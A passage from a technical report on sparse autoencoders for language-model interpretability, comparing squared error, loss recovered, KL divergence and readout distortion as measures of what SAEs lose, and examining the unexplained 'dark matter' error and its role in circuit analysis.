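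The concept may be the wrong standard, though. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and found that none was a subset of its supposed parent. In one example, the parent meant "s near the start" and the absorbing latent meant "st anywhere", and the two overlapped on tokens such as "stasis". On this view, the gap exists only relative to a human label. Part of the result is unsurprising, because a parent that doesn't fire on the absorbed words can't contain a latent that does. But "st anywhere" also covers words that don't start with S, so it isn't a special case of starting with S.

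The main open question is how the model's later layers process these words. If they use the same "starts with S" direction for "short" as for other S-words, a general latent that is off on "short" misdescribes what the model does. If they mostly respond to "short" through a separate direction, the specific latent is the better description. The switching-off experiment favours the first possibility, but only for a spelling task. Researchers would need to repeat it on ordinary text and with other hierarchies, such as animals or professions.

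Researchers could test readability separately by taking a BatchTopK SAE and a Tree SAE with the same reconstruction error, giving people the labels of each SAE's latents, and asking them to predict what the model will do, including on words where a specific latent has taken over. If people did equally well with both and the BatchTopK labels were no longer than the Tree SAE's, absorption would be a harmless shorthand. None of these papers reports such a test.

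## Reconstruction error or loss recovered as the measure of what is lost

The frontier's vertical axis can show either squared error or how much the model's predictions worsen. These measures can rank two SAEs differently because squared error counts an error of a given size the same in every direction in activation space, while the model's predictions depend much more on some directions than on others.

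### Large errors that do little harm

Let e = x̂ − x be the error in a reconstruction. If the error is small, the model's loss on that token changes by about

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g \cdot e = \sum_j g_j e_j$$

where g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the activation. The squared error is the sum of the e_j², with no g in it.

If the activation is (10, 1) and the gradient of the loss is (−0.01, −0.3), a small decrease in the second number raises the loss 30 times as much as an equal decrease in the first.

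| Dictionary | Reconstruction | Squared error | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 1 | 0.30 |
| B | (8, 1) | 4 | 0.02 |

Dictionary A has a quarter of B's squared error but does 15 times as much harm. Training on squared error favours A, because leaving out a weak signal adds little error even if the model depends on it. The gradient-based SAEs in *Features that Make a Difference* are designed to correct this by using both the activation and the gradient to choose the k active latents. At a given sparsity, their reconstructions preserved the model's performance better.

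The gradient's sign varies between tokens, so an error that raises the loss on one token may lower it on another, and the average hides some of the damage. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved, avoids this because it is never negative. It is zero at the original activation, so it has no first-order term, and for small errors

$$KL \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(g \cdot e)^2\big]$$

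where the average is over next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. Squaring the gradient makes the difference between directions larger. A direction with 30 times the gradient counts 900 times as much.

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a real direction like the first one in the example. It is the direction in which activations vary most at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. A standard SAE reconstructed it faithfully and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from it. They replaced each activation's component along this direction with the component from another text, at every position except the first. The KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 leading principal components. The SAE had therefore used hundreds of latents partly to record variation that mostly doesn't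 affect the model's output.

### Why 99 percent recovered can be a poor score

The Gemma 2 2B SAE on Neuronpedia recovered about 99 percent of the loss, but removing the activation raised the loss from 2.94 to 12.44. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and assigning them equal probability would give a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. The score's zero point is therefore about as bad as uniform guessing, so even a poor reconstruction scores well.

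The next table shows how the score would change with a milder baseline. The loss of 7.00 from replacing every activation with the mean is invented. The last column shows an SAE that does twice the damage.

| Baseline | Loss at baseline | Loss recovered, increase of 0.11 | Loss recovered, increase of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero | 12.44 | 98.8 percent | 97.7 percent |
| Activation set to the mean | 7.00 | 97.3 percent | 94.6 percent |

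With the zero baseline, doubling the damage lowers the score by about one point. The two SAEs rank in the same order with either baseline, because the same baseline applies to all SAEs for the same activations. Comparisons between different parts of a model are less reliable, because removing one layer's contribution to the residual stream usually does far less damage than removing the whole stream. If removing that contribution raised the loss by only 0.3, an SAE that raised the loss by 0.11 would score 63 percent, although it did the same damage as the one that scored 98.8 percent.

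Gao and colleagues propose measuring the effect of inserting an SAE by the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. When they inserted their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2 percent of the loss relative to the zero baseline, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

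Both figures can be true because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If it fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12 percent higher. By the same rule, the increase from 2.94 to 3.05 in Gemma 2 would be equivalent to roughly halving the training compute. A compute equivalent is easier to interpret than a percentage, but calculating it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which outside researchers often don't have. A smaller model with the same loss may also make different mistakes.

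All these scores use cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability given to the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the one that came next, the loss doesn't change and loss recovered is perfect. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.42, so it reflects the change.

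### Explained variance has a baseline too

Explained variance depends on the total variance, which can differ greatly between models. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) gives an example from the middle layers of two Pythia models, using TopK SAEs with an L0 of 8.

| Model | Variance per token | Squared error per token | Explained variance | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
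| Pythia 70M | 227 | 44 | 81 percent | 66 percent |
| Pythia 410M | 4,131 | 161 | 96 percent | 77 percent |

The larger model's SAE looks much better by explained variance only because the variance is 18 times as large. In that layer, the leading principal direction holds between 85 and 92 percent of the variance, so an SAE could explain most of it by getting one direction right. This range follows from the logged participation ratio of 1.18, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of variance in each principal direction.

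The log's author warns that the SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens each, which probably left the larger ones more undertrained. With 100 million tokens and an L0 of 32, the increase in loss fell from 27 to 10 percent for the smaller model and from 29 to 8 percent for the larger one, which reversed their order. The uncertainty ranges for the losses in the table also overlap. The results show why explained variance shouldn't be compared across models, but they don't show that larger models are harder to describe.

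### Whether SAE errors are worse than random ones

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced a model's activations with their SAE reconstructions and, separately, with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more than the random points did, and he called the SAE errors pathological. If SAEs tend to miss exactly what the model uses, a falling squared error could be a misleading sign of progress.

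The result depends heavily on how the random points are chosen. Gurnee chose their directions uniformly from the whole space, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A uniformly random error therefore falls mostly in directions that the model rarely uses. An SAE's error is a missing piece of a real activation, so one would expect it to do more damage.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested fairer baselines on about two million tokens. They took the difference between two random activations, either real ones or synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance, and moved the original activation in that direction. An earlier baseline by Heimersheim and Mendel had moved each activation towards another one, which does extra damage by removing part of the original activation.

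Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's finding with uniformly random directions. With the new baselines, the KL divergence was generally closer to that of the SAE's error, and nearly the same at layer 6. Engels, Smith and Tegmark summarise this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) as the effect disappearing, but Lee and Heimersheim are more cautious because the comparison varied considerably between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to movement towards activations the model produces than to movement in random directions.

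SAE errors thus seem to do about as much harm as other errors that resemble real activations. But Gurnee's measurement is still valid, so it would be wrong to estimate the damage from a given squared error by adding uniform noise of the same size.

### Training on the model's output

Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs to preserve the model's predictions. These SAEs minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction inserted, plus an L1 penalty. A second version also penalises squared error at later layers, to keep the computation there close to the original. Neither version penalises squared error at the layer where the SAE is inserted.

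At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they compared three SAEs that did similar damage to the loss:

| Training target | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss | Average length of reconstruction relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation (standard) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 | 0.92 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 | 0.31 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 | 0.56 |

The lengths exclude the first token of each text, whose activations are unusually long. At a given L0, both end-to-end versions raised the loss less than 45 percent as much as standard SAEs did, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

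The end-to-end SAEs had much larger squared errors, partly because their reconstructions were too short. If a reconstruction is only 31 percent as long as the original, the error must be at least 69 percent as long as the original. The model can still work with such short reconstructions, partly because it rescales activations before using them, so a shorter vector can have much the same effect. The end-to-end SAEs also reconstructed the directions less accurately, which added to the error.

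When Braun and colleagues trained on the output alone with a different random seed, they got quite different latents, so many dictionaries can produce the same predictions. The model may also compute those predictions differently than it does without the dictionary. Adding squared error at later layers made the latents about as repeatable as those of standard SAEs, with little loss of efficiency. This is a good reason to keep some reconstruction term even when the goal is to explain the model's behaviour.

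The lower loss doesn't mean that individual latents have stronger effects. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the directions of single latents in SAEs with an L0 of about 30, and found that the latents of the output-only SAE changed the predictions least. They suggest that this SAE's directions are spread more evenly through the space. They also caution that matching the SAEs on L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs explain more performance at the same L0.

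Part of the improvement in loss is also easy to get without full end-to-end training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* trains on squared error and adds the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. Small adjustments to the language model or to the SAE's output gave similar kinds of improvement, but combining them with the short final round added little. A rank-2 change to the SAE's weights captured more than half the benefit. Standard SAEs therefore seem to share an error that is simple to correct. Two SAEs with largely the same latents could differ noticeably in loss because only one had this correction.

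### Which linear readouts survive

People also use activations for purposes other than next-token prediction. They may train a linear classifier to detect a topic or a false statement, for instance. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, asks how well such readouts work after an SAE has compressed the activations. (The "decoder" in the title is the readout, not the part of the SAE that produces the reconstruction.)

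Stack n activations as the rows of a matrix X. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty ρ on large weights, turns any list of target values y into the predictions K_X y, where

$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1} X^\top$$

Fitting a new readout to the reconstructions X̂ gives a different matrix, K_X̂, in place of K_X. The distortion of target y is the squared distance between K_X y and K_X̂ y. Summing the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices gives a total distortion over all targets.

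Deshpande proves that squared error and L0 together don't determine which readouts are preserved. His example has two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Each uses one latent per activation and has a total squared error of 0.25. With ρ = 0.5, the first SAE causes a distortion of 0.037 in a readout that singles out the first activation and none in a readout that singles out the second. The other SAE does the reverse. The total distortion is also the same, so choosing between the SAEs requires knowing which readout matters.

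Readout distortion also weights strong directions less heavily than squared error does. Consider a simplified setting where a compressor can keep only a few directions. If σ² is the total squared strength along a direction it leaves out, this adds

$$\text{squared error: } \sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{readout distortion: } \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\rho}\right)^2$$

With nρ = 1, a direction with σ² = 9 adds nine times as much squared error as one with σ² = 1, but only about three times as much readout distortion (0.81 against 0.25). Once a readout can easily recover a signal, making the signal stronger adds little to the readout distortion. Minimizing either measure still means keeping the strongest directions first, unless the researcher gives some targets extra weight.

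Deshpande added readout distortion to the training loss of BatchTopK SAEs at one layer of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and a target L0 of 32. In three paired runs, this reduced distortion by 10.6 to 11.4 percent compared with training on squared error alone, while squared error was slightly lower and L0 nearly the same. SAEs trained this way preserved 67 to 69 percent of random targets noticeably better and 9 to 10 percent noticeably worse.

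Other measures didn't improve consistently. On ordinary text, the KL divergence was 1 to 3 percent lower. But on a test where the model has to choose the correct one of two names, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower than with the standard SAEs. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia 160M, small groups of latents also predicted labelled concepts slightly less well. Unlike the model's later layers, a refitted readout can adapt to a changed activation. Rotating all the activations together would leave readout distortion at zero but give the later layers inputs they couldn't use, so Deshpande also keeps squared error in the training loss.

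The GPT-2 result covers only one layer and three pairs, and the gains are modest, but it is direct evidence that two SAEs at nearly the same point on the frontier can preserve different information.

### When two dictionaries change rank

Each measure gives "equal distortion" a different meaning:

| Measure | Two SAEs have equal distortion when |
|---|---|
| Squared error | They miss the same amount of the activation, whether or not the model uses it |
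| Increase in loss | The model predicts the next token equally well on average |
| KL divergence | The model's predictions move equally far from the original ones |
| Readout distortion | Refitted linear readouts change by the same total amount |

Among SAEs that differ only in size, those with lower squared error usually increase the loss less. Gao and colleagues held the type and L0 fixed, varied the number of latents, and found that the increase in loss followed a smooth power law in squared error. The relation differs between types of SAE. At an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs increased the loss less than other types with the same squared error, so an SAE of another type could have slightly lower squared error and still increase the loss more. The relation also broke down when they changed k after training.

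The largest reversals in ranking are likely when SAEs have different training targets. For the three SAEs of Braun and colleagues, the bound used earlier, with 7 bits per strength and an index over the live latents, gives about 1,500 bits per token for the standard SAE, 590 for the output-only SAE and 770 for the third. If the tolerance is an increase in loss of 0.15, all three qualify and the output-only SAE ranks first because it has the shortest code. If the tolerance is instead a squared error that only the standard SAE can meet, the standard SAE ranks first even though it has the longest code.

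## The part of the activation that dictionaries leave unexplained

Every SAE in practical use fails to reconstruct part of the activation, whatever the measure of distortion. Researchers call this missing part dark matter. Scaling results suggest that, at any given L0, a sizeable part of it may remain even with wider dictionaries.

### An error floor

When Gao and colleagues trained wider and wider TopK SAEs, the squared error fell roughly as a power of the width. A pure power law would eventually approach zero. They got a much better fit by adding a constant, and for GPT-4 they fitted the error for n latents and k active ones as

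$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on its size and so sets a floor on the error. With the published coefficients, that floor is an FVU of about 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128. At 16 million latents and k = 32, the first term is only about 0.10, so two thirds of the error would remain however much wider the dictionary became.

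Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor. They guessed that activations might contain some unstructured noise, which is much harder to model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports their test on purely Gaussian data of the same dimension as GPT-2's activations. The error fell with width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for the real activations, so doubling the width removes less than 3 percent of the error on noise but about 16 percent on GPT-2's activations. The error on a mixture of structure and noise would fall quickly at first and then very slowly, which would look like a floor over a limited range of widths. The floor is therefore an extrapolation, and nobody has proved that the error can't fall below it.

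### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error the original activation predicts. They took 329 released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others.

The regressions explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length, although the scores by layer were lower in the first and last few layers. In most layers, the identity of the token, the length of the activation and the model's loss were much worse predictors. For the error vector itself, the regressions explained 15 to 72 percent, and less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. (This second figure averages over dimensions without weighting them by their variance, so it isn't exactly the share of the squared error.)

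Engels and colleagues call the predicted part of the vector linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the activation's variance as dictionaries grew at fixed L0, so nearly all the benefit of a wider dictionary came from reducing linear error. Raising L0 reduced nonlinear error. At four other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, though there were few SAEs to compare.

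For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at an L0 of about 60, their fitted curve is

$$FVU = 0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

This gives 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for about a million. The floor of 0.186 is above the nonlinear share, so some linear error would also remain at any width. Wider SAEs tend to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as narrower ones do. Multiplying a small SAE's squared errors by a single constant predicts a larger SAE's error on each token well.

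Engels and colleagues suggest that the error has three sources: features that the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component that no sparse code can capture, and mistakes that the SAE introduces by getting directions or strengths slightly wrong. They think linear error comes mostly from the first two and nonlinear error mostly from the third. In a test on artificial activations, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as the truth and added known amounts of noise. Their estimates of the dense component and the introduced error closely tracked the noise (correlations of 0.98 and 0.90). But the method failed on sums of random vectors, so it seems to depend on structure in SAE directions.

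### Some linear error is automatic

The original activation partly predicts the error even when an SAE has missed no particular feature. Suppose a number is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the code records only its sign. The best reconstruction is −2 for negative numbers and 2 for positive ones. The error, meaning the original minus the reconstruction, is then 1 when the number is −1 or 3, and −1 when it is −3 or 1. A linear regression on the original number explains 20 percent of the error's variance.

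The FVU in this example is also 20 percent. The linearly predictable share of the error equals the FVU when a decoder minimises squared error and the error is spread evenly over all directions. An SAE with an FVU of 0.31 would therefore score about 31 percent even if it had no particular blind spots.

Engels and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their results exceed the baseline. In the SAE with 16,384 latents, linear and nonlinear error were about equal in size, so the linear share was well above 31 percent. If the error were spread evenly, the regression's prediction would also point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity of 1. They measured about 0.5 when checking whether the regression was only correcting reconstructions that were too short. The SAEs therefore miss some directions much more than others.

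The same arithmetic makes it less surprising, though, that the nonlinear part stays nearly constant. If the error were evenly spread, the nonlinear part's share of the variance would be FVU × (1 − FVU), which falls only from 0.21 to 0.17 when the FVU falls from 0.31 to 0.22. The near-constancy could be partly due to how the two parts are defined.

### Whether the two parts differ in kind

Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether nonlinear error is really different.

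The first uses the length of each part. Suppose a vector is a sum of on-off features at right angles, with strengths 2 and 3 along the unit vectors y₁ and y₂. Its dot product with 2y₁ + 3y₂ equals its squared length, which is 4, 9 or 13 when one or both features are on. A linear regression on a vector made of sparse features should therefore predict its squared length well. The regression did so almost perfectly for whole activations, fairly well for linear error and notably less well for nonlinear error. This suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, although features with varying strengths would also lower the score.

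The second test used two new SAEs, one trained on the linear part of the error from a single Gemma 2 9B SAE and the other on the nonlinear part. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 0.54 for the linear part and about 0.59 for the nonlinear part. The latents for linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test.

The third test added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the language model's lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size.

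The first two tests show a difference between the two parts, though the gaps in the second are small. Both new SAEs explained more than 40 percent of the variance they were trained on, which suggests that neither part is pure noise. The third test matters most to anyone who wants to ignore nonlinear error, because it shows that this error accounts for a proportionate share of the harm to the model's performance.

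They then tried to reduce nonlinear error in two ways. First, they kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for a better set of latents for each activation. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 percent but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a poor choice of latents isn't the main cause of nonlinear error.

The second attempt used SAEs for components that feed into the same layer. Their outputs predicted 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 percent of the total error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50 percent of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues warn that this figure is misleading because the definition of nonlinear error includes the reconstruction.

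### Curved features

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that features occupying several dimensions may also contribute to the floor. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model how an SAE divides its latents among such features and ask whether these features could make scaling worse and add to the dark matter.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for such an effect in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They estimated the local dimension of the activations and the curvature of the surface they lie on. In both models, these estimates predicted how quickly error falls with width, and they predicted it better than layer depth did on held-out blocks of layers.

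Curvature matters because sums of a few fixed directions form flat pieces. A tangent line to a circle of radius 1 has an error of about s²/2 at a small distance s from the point where it touches. A wider dictionary can use more and smaller flat pieces, and halving their size cuts the error to a quarter. Curvature therefore slows improvement, but doesn't by itself imply that some error must remain at infinite width.

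To separate the two properties, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell. Curvature alone explained 51 percent of the variance in the error left at the largest width, compared with 23 percent for the number of dimensions. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

The evidence for a floor in the language models is much weaker. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to fit a floor. At the six layers with enough widths, the floors were higher where curvature and dimension were higher, but six layers are too few to separate the two causes. The larger SAEs also had different training budgets, so some of the apparent floor could come from undertraining.

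### What the remainder costs in bits

Predicting the error from the activation doesn't save any bits, because the receiver doesn't have the activation. In the example with four numbers, the receiver has only the sign. A positive sign leaves 1 and 3 equally likely, so correcting the error still takes a full bit. The regression does show which directions the dictionary captures poorly, and these could then be added to the code. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel for this purpose.

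The receiver *can* use anything already sent. If it has the codes for earlier components, a prediction from them makes the correction shorter.

Counting the bits for the errors, as Ramírez and Sapiro do, also makes it possible to compare two SAEs with unequal errors. The sender only has to correct both reconstructions until they have the same error. If the errors are Gaussian and spread in the same way over d dimensions, the SAE with the larger error needs

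$$\text{extra bits} = \frac{d}{2}\,\log_2\frac{FVU_1}{FVU_2}$$

The formula is standard in rate-distortion theory, but the figures below are this report's own calculations. Each doubling of the unexplained variance adds half a bit per dimension, which matches the earlier figure of one bit for halving the error's typical size. In GPT-2 small, this adds 384 bits per token, about a third of a 1,100-bit code. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, it adds 1,152 bits per token.

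This settles the earlier comparison between an SAE that takes 1,000 bits and misses 20 percent of the variance and one that takes 1,200 bits and misses 15 percent. In GPT-2, the first needs about 159 more bits to match the second's error, so its total is about 41 bits lower. In Gemma 2 2B, it would need about 478 more bits, so its total would be about 278 bits higher. Which SAE gives the shorter description can therefore depend on the number of dimensions in the activation, even when both SAEs' scores stay the same.

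The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The errors are Gaussian. For a given variance, this is the most expensive case, so a structured error would take fewer bits to correct.
- The two errors have the same shape, differing only by a constant factor in every direction.
- The code itself says nothing more about the error, and neither do neighbouring tokens.
- The sender uses an ideal code, and the receiver already knows how much the error varies in each direction.
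- Every direction deserves the same precision, even if the model ignores it.

Counting the bits for the correction also changes which L0 is best. At the 21.6 bits per active latent estimated for GPT-2, another active latent shortens the total description only if it removes more than about 4 percent of the remaining error. If added latents remove less than that, the total is lowest at a smaller L0, and more of the activation goes into a correction that nobody can interpret. Minimizing the total would then push researchers towards the low values of L0 at which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found mixed features.

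### When two dictionaries leave out different things

Suppose two SAEs for GPT-2 have the same FVU, but one spreads its error evenly over all 768 directions and the other's error lies entirely in 100 of them. Halving the FVU would take 384 bits for the first and only 50 for the second. The frontier plot wouldn't show this difference if their L0 were also equal.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on clinical text with the general Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and linear regression predicted less of that error. The general SAEs left out more linear structure that a dictionary could have represented. Some of what looks unexplainable with one dictionary is therefore only a result of the text it was trained on.

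As in the Pythia models, explained variance can mostly reflect how well an SAE reconstructs one very strong direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much error this hides in models where a few unusually large values create such a direction. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, then approximately

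$$FVU_{\text{outside the direction}} = \frac{FVU}{1 - w}$$

Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the strongest direction. In GPT-2, that direction holds 97 percent of the variance. Two GPT-2 SAEs that explain 99.6 and 99.2 percent of the total would look nearly identical, but they would miss about 13 and 27 percent of the variance outside this direction. By the formula above, their description lengths differ by 384 bits, because the gap depends on the ratio between their errors rather than the difference between the two percentages.

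Delisle and Tan remove the strong direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active latents, this reduced the error outside that direction by 33.9 percent in Qwen, but by less than 5 percent in the other models they tested. L0 doesn't count the one extra number per token that the receiver needs for this direction, but that number takes few bits.

### Error terms in circuits

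Circuit analysis traces how latents affect later latents and the model's output. If researchers dropped the reconstruction errors, they would be tracing a degraded model. Marks and colleagues therefore treated each error as a node alongside the latents and kept the nodes with large effects on the output. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applies their method to a classifier that predicts people's professions, and its diagrams include error terms that influence the result.

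A circuit that includes error nodes can match the original model perfectly because the errors supply what the latents miss, so its agreement with the model is not evidence that the latents explain the model. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Marks and colleagues found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted their circuits, while removing those for attention and MLP layers disrupted them less.

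Error nodes also make circuits look simpler than they are. A diagram may show an error and a latent as similar shapes, but in GPT-2 the latent takes about 20 bits to specify, while the error is a vector of 768 numbers with no known interpretation. Counting the active latents in a circuit leaves out the information needed to specify the error.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much of a circuit's influence depends on errors. Their replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels only through latents. In an 18-layer model, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents scored 0.61, and separate transcoders of the same total size scored 0.37. With the cross-layer transcoder, 39 percent of the influence therefore still passed through at least one error node. This figure isn't comparable to an FVU of 0.39, because FVU measures a share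 of variance rather than of influence.

Much of the improvement seems to come from shorter paths. The average path had 3.7 steps with the separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. The completeness score, which measures individual connections instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. If each step avoided errors at those rates, the chance of avoiding them along a whole path would be about 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, close to the two replacement scores. This rough check suggests that the cross-layer transcoder helps more by shortening paths than by reducing the error at each step.

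Predicting errors from earlier components, as Engels and colleagues tried to do, could help here. If earlier latents explain 10 percent of an error's variance, a circuit can attribute that part to them. A receiver that already had the codes for those latents would also need about 270 fewer bits per token in Gemma 2 9B, under the Gaussian model.

### Whether an explanation should leave noise out

Someone might object that a good explanation should leave out noise, just as a person explaining a noisy recording doesn't have to describe the hiss. On this view, adding 384 bits when the error doubles penalises an SAE for ignoring something nobody needs to understand.

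There is some evidence that much of an activation's variance matters little. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split vectors for concepts into two parts. The first part, built from directions that strongly affect the model's output words, held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping this part for that of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in only 5 percent. The experiment used a proprietary model and hasn't been independently repeated, and it didn't test what SAEs leave out. Still, it makes scoring the unexplained part of an activation by its variance alone hard to defend.

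The reply does much less to justify ignoring SAE errors altogether. Linear regressions can detect structure in the errors, new SAEs can partly reconstruct them, and specialised training recovers some of what general SAEs miss. Both linear and nonlinear error affect the model's predictions, and circuits can fail without their error terms. Some of the remainder may be noise, but the claim that all of it is noise needs evidence.

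One could test the claim by adding a different token's error to each reconstruction. If the model's predictions stayed close to the original ones, the exact error wouldn't matter, and a description could give its typical size instead of its 768 numbers. If the predictions changed a lot, the model would be using token-specific information in the error, and an explanation that left it out would be incomplete.
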